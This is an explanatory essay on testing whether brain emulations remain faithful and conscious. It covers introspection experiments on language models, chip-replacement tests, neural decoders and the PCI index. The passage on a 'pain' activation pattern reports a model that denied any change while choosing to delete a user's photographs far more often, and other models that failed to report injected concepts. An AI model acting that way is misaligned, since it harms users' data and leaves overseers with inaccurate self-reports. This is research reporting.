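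In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated the insula itself. Patients reported something at 67% of sites toward the back and 32% toward the front. At the very front, 81 of 93 electrodes produced no report. Yet this area became active when patients had to spot a rare target and stop themselves from clicking a mouse.

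So a part of the brain can be active during a task and still give the patient nothing to report when doctors stimulate it. A fault there might change how the emulated Dave reacts to surprises without making him feel different. But the current may not have disrupted the area's function, in which case the patients had nothing to notice.

Conditions in these studies favored noticing the change, because it began suddenly while the patient was waiting for it. A scanning fault would be present from the start of the emulation.

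### Inserting concepts into language models

Language models are the only talking systems in which researchers have tried something close to the whole test, with known internal changes and unaltered controls. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes on long lists of numbers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded these numbers as a model was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that roughly represented bread. In an unrelated conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought", added the pattern to the model's activity, and asked whether it detected one.

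The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials with the most effective settings. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the insertion from seeing the concept in its own output. In 100 trials without an inserted concept, it never claimed to detect one.

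Some failures resembled those of patients whose behavior contradicts what they say. With "ocean" inserted, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, it began to deny that anything was there, described its mental state as typical "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

Lindsey also asked the model "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. This question is closer to what someone might ask an emulated subject. The model's answer was yes in 42% of trials with an inserted concept and 20% of trials without one, a d′ of about 0.64. But only 2 of the 50 answers with an inserted concept suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

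Training and instructions make a large difference to whether a model reports an inserted concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* tested several versions of Google's Gemma 3. The version trained only to predict text reported a concept about equally often whether or not one had been inserted. After training as an assistant, the model stopped giving false alarms but missed most insertions. The researchers suspected that this training had also taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed a pattern of activity involved in refusing requests.

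| Version of Gemma 3 | Reports an inserted concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Trained as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

By these figures, d′ is about zero for the first version and 1.8 for the last. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised another model's detection rate for inserted concepts from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Before it was given the document, the model answered that no concept had been inserted, even though its internal activity showed clear signs of one.

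An emulated person might keep quiet about a change because the clinic had told him that a good emulation feels no different. Interviewers would therefore have to measure error rates with the same instructions and questions they planned to use on real customers.

Models are often better at detecting a change than at identifying it. In *Did I See It or Think It? (2026)*, one model detected 61% of inserted concepts with no false alarms, but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic (2026)* also found no false alarms in 80 control trials across two models, but many wrong guesses about which concept had been inserted. Some people with head injuries seem to be in a similar position. They agree with their relatives that they have changed, but not about how.

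An emulation that correctly says yes when asked whether it notices an alteration may not have noticed it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT) (2026)* reports that inserting a concept into a small model can push it toward saying yes to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey checked for this effect in Claude Opus 4.1 and did not find it. Interviewers could check for it in an emulation by mixing in questions whose answer should clearly be no.

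In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) left some models' internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had done well at detecting real insertions often reported an insertion here too. Even when the researchers offered "the text influenced you" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart. They may have been detecting only that something was odd. An emulated person in a strange body could make the same mistake, so the unaltered copies in any test need the same strange body as the altered ones.

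Ferrara made various internal changes to eight other, fairly small models, and none could tell the altered trials from the unaltered ones better than chance. The models and the changes both differed from Lindsey's, so the results don't directly conflict. After special training, one model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, though the alterations had not appeared in its training. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so researchers adjust them slightly before calculating it. Here the adjustment gives 5.15, about the highest d′ possible with 100 trials of each kind.

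None of these rates would apply to a brain emulation, which would inherit whatever self-monitoring a human brain has. Many of the models are also much less capable than the best ones now available.

### A change of mood that models don't mention

Another experiment comes closer to a uniform emotional shift. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) inserted a pattern that earlier researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. In one version, Ferrara kept the pattern active throughout the task, the question about what had changed, and the model's answer, so the model had no unaffected part of the task to compare with the rest.

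With the pain pattern at about the strength the earlier researchers had used, the five models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. The largest model reported no change every time. Yet when Ferrara made it choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs about 80% of the time under the pain pattern, compared with 29% under a sadness pattern.

A simple statistical classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity at least 98% of the time, so the information was there to report. With training, four of the models learned to report the pattern almost perfectly. When the alteration was stronger, an unaltered copy that read the altered model's answers recognized pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the model. So the altered model had changed in ways that an unaltered copy could sometimes detect but that the altered model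 didn't describe.

However, "pain" may be the wrong name for the state. In one model the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never words for physical pain, so a model that doesn't answer "pain" may still have noticed the change. But most of the models also usually answered that nothing had changed, which a wrong name doesn't explain as easily. Fear and sadness had some effect on how the models described themselves, but not consistently.

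### Faults that nobody thought to make

A test with known alterations measures only how well subjects notice the alterations engineers choose to make, which may be easier to notice than real scanning errors. Claude Opus 4.1 detected random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger than the concepts it noticed best. The model that reported 61% of inserted concepts reported 9% of random patterns. If scanning errors are more like random patterns than inserted concepts, a test that used meaningful changes would make self-reports look too reliable.

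Engineers could reduce this problem by imitating the faults they expect. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with versions that use different time steps or less precise numbers, which would be easy to run. Engineers could also delete synapses at the rate their software tends to miss them. But they could only imitate the faults they knew about.

The "unaltered" copies are also unaltered only relative to the emulation engineers started from. If the scan had already dulled Dave's emotions, every copy would share the fault, and the ten complaints engineers counted as false alarms might be correct.

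### The cost of making damaged copies

If emulations are conscious, the example above would create 100 people with deliberate brain damage and 100 undamaged people who would also need somewhere to live. Sandberg (2014) reviews these problems in *Ethics of brain emulations*. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. By that standard, if it would be wrong to let a biological person in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He warns that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

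Unlike in Sandberg's hard cases, engineers who introduced a fault deliberately would know what they had changed and could usually change it back. But replacing a damaged copy with an earlier backup would erase whatever it had lived through since, and the copy might object. Dave could agree to the experiment before his scan, and his copies would remember agreeing, though they might feel differently once they were damaged. Linssen and Koene think the companies running emulations should be liable for defects that arise during uploading, and it would be odd to hold them less responsible for defects they introduced on purpose.

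Using animals would only partly solve the problem. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* predicts that researchers will emulate animals before people, but Sandberg argues there that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated one's. A mouse also can't say whether it feels the same as before.

The gentlest version of the test would make a mild change to a running emulation for an hour, with its consent, and then undo the change without erasing its memory of that hour. Nobody would have to live with the damage or be deleted. But the subject would feel the change begin and end, as the epilepsy patients do, and would probably notice more than someone who woke up with the fault. Engineers who used the subjects' detection rate to judge a newly scanned person's report that "nothing has changed" would therefore trust that report too much.

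## Tests that join artificial parts to a living brain

Engineers can't copy and alter an emulation until they have one, and skeptics will doubt that the copies feel anything. Two proposals avoid both problems by questioning someone who still has at least half of a living brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe devised them to test whether machines can be conscious, but similar procedures could also show whether an artificial part does the job of the tissue it replaces.

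### Replacing a small part

In Schneider's chip test, surgeons replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip, while the patient stays awake and says whether any experience has gone. Schneider (2016) gives the example of losing part of the visual field, which she thinks the patient would probably notice. As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe the test, surgeons could first suppress the living region temporarily and let the chip take over its function. If the patient notices no loss, the surgeons move on to another region, and the chips pass completely if they replace the whole brain without the patient detecting any loss. Schneider wouldn't trust a fully artificial brain to report on itself, but she would trust someone who had just had one small part replaced, because neither intelligence nor consciousness is likely to vanish with a single part.

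If the patient reports feeling no different, that counts in the chip's favor. In *Artificial You*, Schneider adds that neuroscientists should examine the patient for unusual deficits of consciousness. If they find none, chips of that kind may be the right material for consciousness. A machine made of them might still feel nothing, since it could lack something else consciousness requires, such as attention or working memory. A single report of loss proves little, because the designers can try again. But if they were still failing after ten years, Schneider would take that as strong evidence that machines made of such chips are not conscious.

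### Replacing half the brain

Watanabe proposes replacing one hemisphere of a person's brain with an artificial one and asking whether the left and right halves of the person's view form a single whole. According to *Career Exploration* (2020), the announcement of his lecture at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), a yes would show that the artificial hemisphere is conscious and that its consciousness is linked with that of the living one.

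Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes how surgeons would cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles of fibers that connect the hemispheres, then insert a flat chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibers to grow onto the chip, which could then exchange signals with them. The artificial hemisphere would be a simulated network of neurons, wired from images of dead people's brains and trained on a lifetime's worth of video, so it would be generic rather than a copy of the hemisphere it replaced. The proposal remains theoretical. The University of Tokyo's list of Watanabe's work up to 2026 includes models of the fruit fly's visual system but no trial of the hemisphere test.

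Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, mention a blind patient who reported simple visual sensations when researchers stimulated his visual cortex through implanted electrodes, but that cortex was alive, so his own tissue may have produced the experience. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that connecting a machine to the brain only through the fibers between the hemispheres would avoid this problem. Those fibers don't carry everything a person consciously sees, so if the person saw the machine's half of the scene in full detail, the machine itself would have to be producing the experience.

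The argument assumes that each hemisphere of an intact brain has its own visual consciousness, which Watanabe calls a "master-master" arrangement. He took the idea from research on split-brain patients, though Pinto's team disputes in *Split brain* (2017) that these patients have two streams of consciousness.

### A better witness

Watanabe argues on his University of Tokyo page that neither watching a machine nor inspecting its mechanisms can show whether it is conscious. We have to connect a brain to it and test it by "seeing for ourselves", as Watanabe (2024) puts it in *Creating Conscious Machines*.

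This approach has the advantage that nobody doubts the patient is conscious, since nearly all of her brain is unchanged after a chip replaces a small part of it. She can also compare her experience with what it was a few minutes earlier, whereas an emulated person has only memories that went through a scan. Because she keeps her body, she won't mistake the strangeness of a new one for a fault in the chip.

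If surgeons only suppress the living region, they can switch between it and the chip many times. Suppose they do this in random order, and neither the patient nor the interviewer knows which is active. If she says "chip" in 90 of 100 trials with the chip and 10 of 100 with her own tissue, d′ is about 2.6, so she can easily tell the difference. The test doesn't require creating damaged copies. However, suppressing a region might cause a sensation, so the trials with living tissue would need a convincing imitation of the procedure.

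Watanabe's test lacks some of these advantages because surgeons can't easily put a hemisphere back. The person has to compare the present with a time before a major operation, using half the original brain.

### When the chip works perfectly

If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the old tissue would have sent, the patient will say "no different" whether or not the chip supports experience, just as Dave would in Chalmers's thought experiment when the switch is flipped. Having a living witness doesn't help, because although nobody doubts that she is conscious of something, she may be wrong about whether one part of her experience has gone. For this reason, Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test shouldn't persuade a doubter.

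For the same reason, Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that no experiment could support the view that living tissue matters because of what it is made of rather than how it processes information. They add that anyone who holds this view must also doubt the blind patient's reports, because an artificial implant caused the sensations. That seems too strong, since such a person could reply that the implant stimulated living cortex.

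Schneider considers "sham" chips, which would make the patient believe she was having experiences that she had lost. Schneider replies that building them would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so researchers would know about it, and she proposes a global ban. But a good replacement could mislead the patient without anyone intending it to, as in Udell and Schwitzgebel's example of the man who says he is thirsty.

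Schneider's better reply is that real chips probably won't be exact duplicates of the tissue they replace. Some might work faster and others might be crude copies, so the patient's answer is no longer certain in advance.

### When the chip works badly

If the patient now says that part of her view has disappeared, the chip's material may not be the cause. The surgeons could have connected the chip badly, or its designers could have got its timing wrong. A reader who commented on Schneider's proposal raised another possibility by imagining that surgeons use part of a friend's brain instead of a chip. That tissue can support consciousness, but the patient might not share any experience it produced. Similarly, a chip might have experiences that the patient can't report.

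Schneider therefore relies on repeated failure. Repeated failure is stronger evidence against the material if each chip was likely to work had the material been suitable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the material is suitable, and that if it is, each design has a one-in-five chance of working. Ten independent failures would lower the 50% to about 10%. But if each design had only a one-in-a-hundred chance, ten failures would lower it only to about 47%. The failures might also not be independent, because all the designers could be overlooking the same feature of neurons.

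Even a long run of failures would support only some of the views on which machines can't be conscious. If living tissue processes information in ways that no chip can, every chip will send the wrong signals, so we should expect failures. But if tissue matters only because of what it is made of, a good chip will pass the test even though the experience has gone, and a bad chip will fail for ordinary engineering reasons. We should then expect no more failures than if chips could support experience, so failures wouldn't be evidence for this second view.

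Klatzmann and Doerig think scientists can test the claim about information processing if its supporters say which biological feature matters and how it affects consciousness. One candidate is dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines the signals that reach its branches. Experiments have linked it to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't reproduce its relevant features.

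In a version of the chip test, surgeons could try two silicon chips that differ only in whether they reproduce dendritic integration, and ask the patient whether either leaves a gap in her experience. If she reported a gap only with the chip that lacked it, that would be evidence that dendritic integration affects what people experience, or at least what they can report. It would not be evidence against silicon, since both chips would be made of it.

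### Watanabe's answer

Watanabe's test faces the same difficulty. If the machine replaces the right hemisphere and the living left hemisphere controls speech, the left hemisphere gets information about the machine's processing mainly through the link between them. The person would therefore give the same yes answer even if the machine felt nothing, as long as it sent the right signals.

The left hemisphere might say yes without receiving anything useful from the machine. Split-brain patients typically said they felt no different after their operations, although they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. The researchers could ask about the view and also give the person that task, but success would show only that enough information had crossed the link.

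Watanabe argues in response that if the machine is conscious, it should be possible to show it two objects that the person can tell apart by sight, even though the signals crossing the link carry no information about which is which. The signals alone could not then explain the person's answer. He admits that this is "clearly violating the law of physics", but thinks something similar probably happens in every intact brain.

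To explain how, Watanabe divides the brain's activity into two components. The average activity over time supplies the content of experience, such as the shape of an object, and the irregular fluctuations around that average are what he takes to be consciousness itself. A change in content sends a wave through the fluctuations, and because they are chaotic, even a small local change affects the whole pattern. Working backward from the fluctuations to the original change would require knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision. He concludes that what passes between the hemispheres is not information in the normal sense.

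This doesn't solve the problem. Fluctuations that cross the link are physical signals, even if no observer could decode them. A machine that sent the same fluctuations without feeling anything would get the same answer from the person. If everything that crosses the link is the same for both objects, then under known physics the living hemisphere can't tell them apart through the link. If someone did tell them apart reliably, researchers would first have to rule out other explanations, such as the person seeing small movements of the hand that the machine controls.

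Watanabe also proposes an animal test of his hypothesis that would not need an artificial hemisphere. Researchers would cut the fibers between an animal's two hemispheres and replace them with an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. The animal would then try to match objects shown on the left and right. Watanabe would count it as strong support if the animal succeeded with the filter off but failed with it on. But the animal might instead fail because the fluctuations had carried useful information, or because the filter had also removed some of the ordinary signal.

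### Checking parts before a scan

Joining artificial parts to a living brain is more promising as a way of finding faults. Suppose engineers who plan to emulate Dave have modeled the region of his brain that processes color. They connect the model to his brain and switch between it and the living region while he looks at a red armchair. If he says the chair turns brown whenever the model takes over, they know the model needs work. They don't have to settle whether a chip can feel anything, because they are only comparing the model with the tissue it is meant to imitate.

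Dave could try one artificial part at a time and switch back to his own tissue, so he might notice faults that his emulation would miss, such as a uniform weakening of every emotion.

Udell and Schwitzgebel see a similar use for gradual replacement. A complete emulation might behave like the original but work quite differently inside, for example by passing signals mostly in one direction where the brain also sends many back. Outsiders might find this hard to detect, but replacing the brain in stages could reveal it, presumably because each artificial part would have to exchange signals with the living tissue around it.

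Dave wouldn't notice every fault. When doctors stimulate some parts of the brain, people have nothing to report, and an artificial part could also damage the systems he uses to monitor himself. Small errors could add up too. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that people may miss a change more easily when it happens gradually. If each of a hundred parts dulled Dave's feelings very slightly, he might approve them all. Engineers could guard against this by keeping the living tissue intact and occasionally switching off all the artificial parts at once.

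An emulation made after Dave's death could not be checked this way, because no living brain would remain to connect it to. If engineers had tested artificial parts on him while he was alive, his approval would be some reason to trust their methods. But the final emulation would come from a new scan of his whole brain, which might miss synapses that the earlier tests did not cover.

Watanabe has a different objection to emulating people from scans of dead brains. He thinks the original person would not be the one who lived on. According to Research Features, he would instead connect artificial hemispheres to a living brain and gradually transfer its memories to them. When the living hemisphere recalled something, the artificial one would recall it too and store it. When the living hemispheres died, the artificial ones would carry on.

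The person could describe any changes during the transfer, while there was still living tissue to compare with. After the living hemispheres died, a statement such as "I'm still here" would come from an entirely artificial brain, so people would have the same reasons to doubt it as any other emulated person's report.

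## Checks of inner states that do not ask the emulated subject

Relatives might notice that the emulated Dave has become cold, and a blindfolded smell test could reveal that he can no longer smell a lemon. But both methods depend on what he says and does. If he has become miserable but still behaves as he used to, neither will detect it, and if his self-monitoring is damaged, he may not notice it either. His brain may still register the change, just as some stroke patients who deny their paralysis are slowed by words about it. Engineers could look for such changes by comparing recordings of the emulation's inner activity with recordings of the original's, but they would have to make most of the original's recordings while Dave was alive.

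### Reading perceptions and feelings from brain activity

A decoder is a program that infers from someone's brain activity what they are seeing or feeling. To train one for Dave, researchers would record his brain activity while he looked at faces, listened to his favorite records or held his hand in painfully cold water. They would label each recording with what was happening or what he said he felt. They would then play the same records to the emulated Dave and run the decoder on his simulated brain activity. If he said he loved the music but the decoder detected no sign of Dave's usual enjoyment, the engineers would have reason to look for a fault.

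Decoders already work well for some perceptions. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, trained decoders on people looking at pictures. Some participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Others were scanned with MRI, which tracks blood flow, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field. The table shows roughly how often the decoders were right.

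| | Face or object? Back of brain | Face or object? Front of brain | Which way is the face turned? Back of brain | Which way is the face turned? Front of brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Electrodes in the brain | over 95% | 70% | 95% | no better than guessing |
| MRI | 75% | 60% | 45% | no better than guessing |
| MEG | better than guessing | better than guessing | 75% | 35% |

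The face-or-object decoders also worked when participants did a different task from the one used in training, so they weren't just detecting the task. But the electrode results came from pooling data from 583 electrodes at the back of the brain in 29 patients, about 20 per patient, so a decoder trained on Dave alone would probably do worse. The best results for the direction of a face also depended on averaging several viewings.

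Emotions are harder to decode, since reviews of many studies have found no stable pattern of brain activity for each emotion, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. A decoder for Dave might still succeed, because it would have to recognize only his sadness and not everyone's, but researchers would need to confirm that it still worked on him weeks later. Pain is further complicated because detecting an injury, wanting to avoid it and finding it unpleasant can each occur without the others, so a pain decoder might track the wrong one.

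In principle, decoders could detect a uniform weakening of every emotion, because a recording made before the scan would not have weakened along with the emulated Dave's feelings and memories. But the engineers would have to compare the strength of the activity in the recording and the emulation, because a decoder that only picked the most likely emotion could be right every time about an emulation whose emotions were half as strong as Dave's.

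Engineers also couldn't apply Dave's decoder directly to the emulation, because the decoder would have learned from something like voltages on his scalp, and an emulation has no scalp. Researchers who study the brain's electrical signals already use a forward model, which *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes as a way to calculate how currents in the brain contribute to the signal at each sensor. Engineers could apply one to the emulation's simulated currents and give the result to the decoder, but an error in the forward model could look like a fault in the emulation. They couldn't avoid this by training the decoder on Dave's individual neurons, because according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

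Zanichelli and colleagues expect modelers to use recordings both to set a model's parameters and to check the result. As with self-reports, a match would be weak evidence if engineers had tuned the emulation to produce it, so they would need to reserve some recordings for checking only.

Dave should also have a say in which decoders anyone uses. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could read an emulated person's memories and mental states fairly easily, since they would have access to all the brain's activity. A check for faults could therefore reveal things Dave had never told anyone.

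### Sweat, pupils and startle

The body reacts to events in ways people can't easily control. Skin conducts electricity better when the sweat glands are active, pupils widen with excitement as well as in the dark, and a sudden loud noise makes people blink, usually harder if they are already afraid. Researchers could measure these responses while Dave watched a frightening film, repeat the session on several days to learn how much his responses normally varied, and then show the film to his emulation. Even if the simulated body had no sweat glands, engineers could record the signals the emulated brain sent to activate them.

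Suppose the emulated Dave says that horror films terrify him as much as ever, but the signals to his sweat glands hardly change when he watches one. He may be repeating something that used to be true of Dave. Like decoders, these responses might reveal that an emotion has weakened without the subject noticing.

Bodily responses are less informative about which emotion someone is having. Sweating can accompany fear or delight, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige report that research has not found a stable pattern of bodily responses for each emotion. A normal response also doesn't guarantee a normal feeling. The brain can control defensive reactions without the person consciously feeling afraid, and wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly different brain systems. An emulated Dave might be as eager as ever to put on a favorite record but get little pleasure from it.

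The new body could also change the responses even if the brain model is accurate. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe a 2026 experiment in which people were better at detecting faint images while breathing in. An emulation whose body didn't breathe might not show this effect. If everyone's emulation differed from the original in the same way, engineers should suspect the body before any one person's scan.

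Researchers also have no validated way to tell, without asking, whether someone is aware of signals from their own body. Engineers could see that the emulated Dave's simulated heart was racing, but not whether he felt it.

### Working out what someone sees from their eyes

If a different picture reaches each eye, most people see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture changes. Researchers call this binocular rivalry, and they traditionally asked people to press a button when what they saw switched. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review, explains that reporting an experience requires attention and self-examination, so the recorded brain activity may come from the reporting rather than the experience. To avoid this problem, Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed "no-report" methods in 2015, which infer the experience from something else. For example, if the two pictures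 drift in opposite directions, a person's eyes tend to follow the one they are seeing.

Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, recorded from neurons in face-processing areas of macaque monkeys and used the monkeys' eye movements to infer which picture they were seeing. The activity of many of the neurons changed with the picture the monkey was apparently seeing, even though the monkey wasn't reporting anything.

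Engineers could compare how often the view switches, and how long each picture lasts, in Dave and in his emulation. They could also compare the emulated Dave's eye movements with what he says he sees. If he says he sees a house while his eyes are following a drifting face, either his vision or his account of it needs checking. This method might reveal an emulated equivalent of Anton syndrome, in which blind people deny that they are blind.

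Eye movements are an imperfect guide to experience. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes the criticism that they may track processes that come before awareness, such as keeping the image steady on the retina. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that people in no-report studies may still be silently judging what they see. This silent judging matters to scientists trying to isolate the brain activity behind an experience, but less to engineers, who only want evidence that doesn't depend on the emulated Dave's answers. The more serious limitation for engineers is that the method works mainly for vision, so it can't show what Dave's grief is like.

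Hesse and Tsao could decode both the picture that the monkey was seeing and the one that it wasn't from the same neurons. So a decoder could detect a face in the emulated Dave's visual areas when he isn't seeing one. Researchers would have to train the decoder to distinguish seen pictures from unseen ones, which they could do while Dave was experiencing rivalry.

### An index of consciousness that works on patients who cannot respond

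Doctors sometimes need to know whether a patient who doesn't respond is conscious at all. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, for this purpose. Researchers use a magnetic coil to send a pulse into the brain's outer layer, the cortex, and record the electrical response at the scalp for the first 300 milliseconds. They estimate which patches of cortex responded and when, then write the result as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each patch and a column for each moment. A standard compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the table, and the index is

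PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H is the entropy, which depends only on the share of ones and equals 1 when half the entries are ones. A large random table would score about 1.

The index is low if only a small area responds. It is also low if much of the cortex responds in the same way, because the rows of the table then repeat one another. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake and 0.21 in deep sleep. A stronger pulse during sleep set off activity across much of the cortex, but the score was only 0.23.

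| | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake and healthy (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
| Partly sedated (6 people) | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-dreaming sleep or anesthesia (24 people) | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Conscious but almost completely paralyzed (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

Researchers generally take an index score below 0.31 as a sign of unconsciousness. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* notes that the index stays high in dreaming sleep and under the anesthetic ketamine, when people don't respond but may have vivid dreams or hallucinations. In a later sample of 24 patients, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* found scores above the cutoff in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients. Four of the 11 patients who had shown no sign of awareness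 also scored above it. These four could not be asked about their experience, so it is unclear whether they were conscious or the index was wrong.

The index would be easy to calculate for an emulation. Engineers could apply the pulse directly to the simulated cortex, without the loud click and the tap on the scalp that complicate recordings from living people. The subject probably couldn't fake a score, since *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* reports no sign that people can control theirs.

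But the index estimates how conscious someone is, not who they are or what they feel. All 32 healthy people scored within the same fairly narrow range when awake, so an emulation of a stranger could easily get Dave's score. An emulation of Dave that had forgotten his sister's wedding or stopped caring about his friends could easily get it too. A score of 0.2 during a lively conversation would suggest that something was badly wrong with the emulation, but a normal score would be only weak evidence that it was faithful.

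A normal score would not prove that the emulation was conscious, either. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* calculated the index for a model of the whole brain and found higher scores when the model's settings resembled wakefulness than when they resembled deep sleep. Few people would think that such a model becomes conscious when its settings change, because models of this type are crude. In the version that Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) describe in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, the brain has only 68 regions, and a few equations represent the average activity of all the neurons in each one.

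The scores may also mean something different outside a living brain. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small software agents and gave one a shared workspace through which its parts exchanged information. This agent scored lower on a version of the index than simpler agents did, although some theories suggest it should score higher. Phua stresses that none of the agents is conscious.

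The index can lose much of its precision even in models based on real patients. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* simulated pulses in models of healthy people and of patients with impaired consciousness, using a related index with a different scale. That index averaged 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones, but values varied so much within each group that one person's value would be a poor guide to their condition. An accurate emulation would be far closer to a real brain than any of these models, but engineers would still have to check that the usual threshold applied to it.

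### Theories that give opposite verdicts

Scientists disagree about whether to examine the emulation's simulated neurons at all. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do as separate pieces, which the theory measures with a quantity called phi. Its supporters therefore examine the computer's circuits rather than the brain they simulate. In an ordinary computer, each component directly affects only a few others at a time, and the same chips could run an unrelated program, such as a spreadsheet. Supporters conclude that an emulation on such a machine would have almost no experience, whatever it said about itself. They might conclude otherwise if the emulation were moved to hardware whose physical parts were connected like neurons, even though the emulated person would still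 say the same things.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for memory, speech and planning at the same time. An emulation that reproduced Dave's brain would reproduce the broadcasting, so the emulation could be conscious under the theory. The basic idea doesn't require real neurons to do the broadcasting, though someone could add that requirement.

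This disagreement makes the complexity index harder to interpret. Researchers often justify the index with integrated information theory. But even if the emulation's simulated neurons gave a healthy score of 0.55, the theory's supporters could maintain that the computer running them felt next to nothing.

Ferrante and colleagues trained their decoders as part of a large test of these two theories. Supporters of both agreed in advance on what would count as a failure, and neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

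Supporters of workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because both events change what a person is conscious of. None of the 655 electrodes there recorded both bursts. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which particular face or object people were looking at, though they could see it clearly.

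Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the picture was visible. The recordings did not show this, but this failure is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. However, activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicts. An additional analysis also found brief links between visual and prefrontal areas at about the time that workspace theory predicts. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner.

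Even a clear winner would not have settled whether an emulation can be conscious. Both theories combine a general claim about what consciousness is with a proposal about where in the brain it happens, and Ferrante and colleagues tested only the proposals about the brain. A supporter whose prediction failed could place the workspace, or the region with the most phi, elsewhere in the brain and keep the general claim. But the two sides' disagreement about computers is over the general claims.

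Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also point out that different theories often make the same prediction. Some other theories also expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the details of what people see, so the missing details count against those theories too and don't show which theory is right. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for the next test, in monkeys and mice. That test may provide the single-neuron recordings that the human experiment lacked, but it will also be limited to brains made of living tissue.

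### The objection that every check began with a report

All these checks depend on testimony at some point. Engineers would train Dave's decoder to recognize his enjoyment using recordings made when he said he was enjoying something. Before anyone used the complexity index to draw conclusions about silent patients, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) tested it on 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes such reports as our best access to conscious states. A critic could therefore say that engineers who distrust the emulated Dave's reports still rely on someone's reports, though less openly.

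The reply is that these checks rely on reports from healthy people and from Dave before the scan. A fault in the scan cannot have distorted what he said earlier. His earlier reports would also describe what he felt at the time, and people report current feelings more reliably than changes in their feelings.

This is a good reply when the question is whether the emulation is faithful. If the scan has weakened the emulated Dave's emotions, the damaged parts of his brain affect his answers but did not affect the old recordings. A mismatch with those recordings would be evidence he couldn't have supplied himself.

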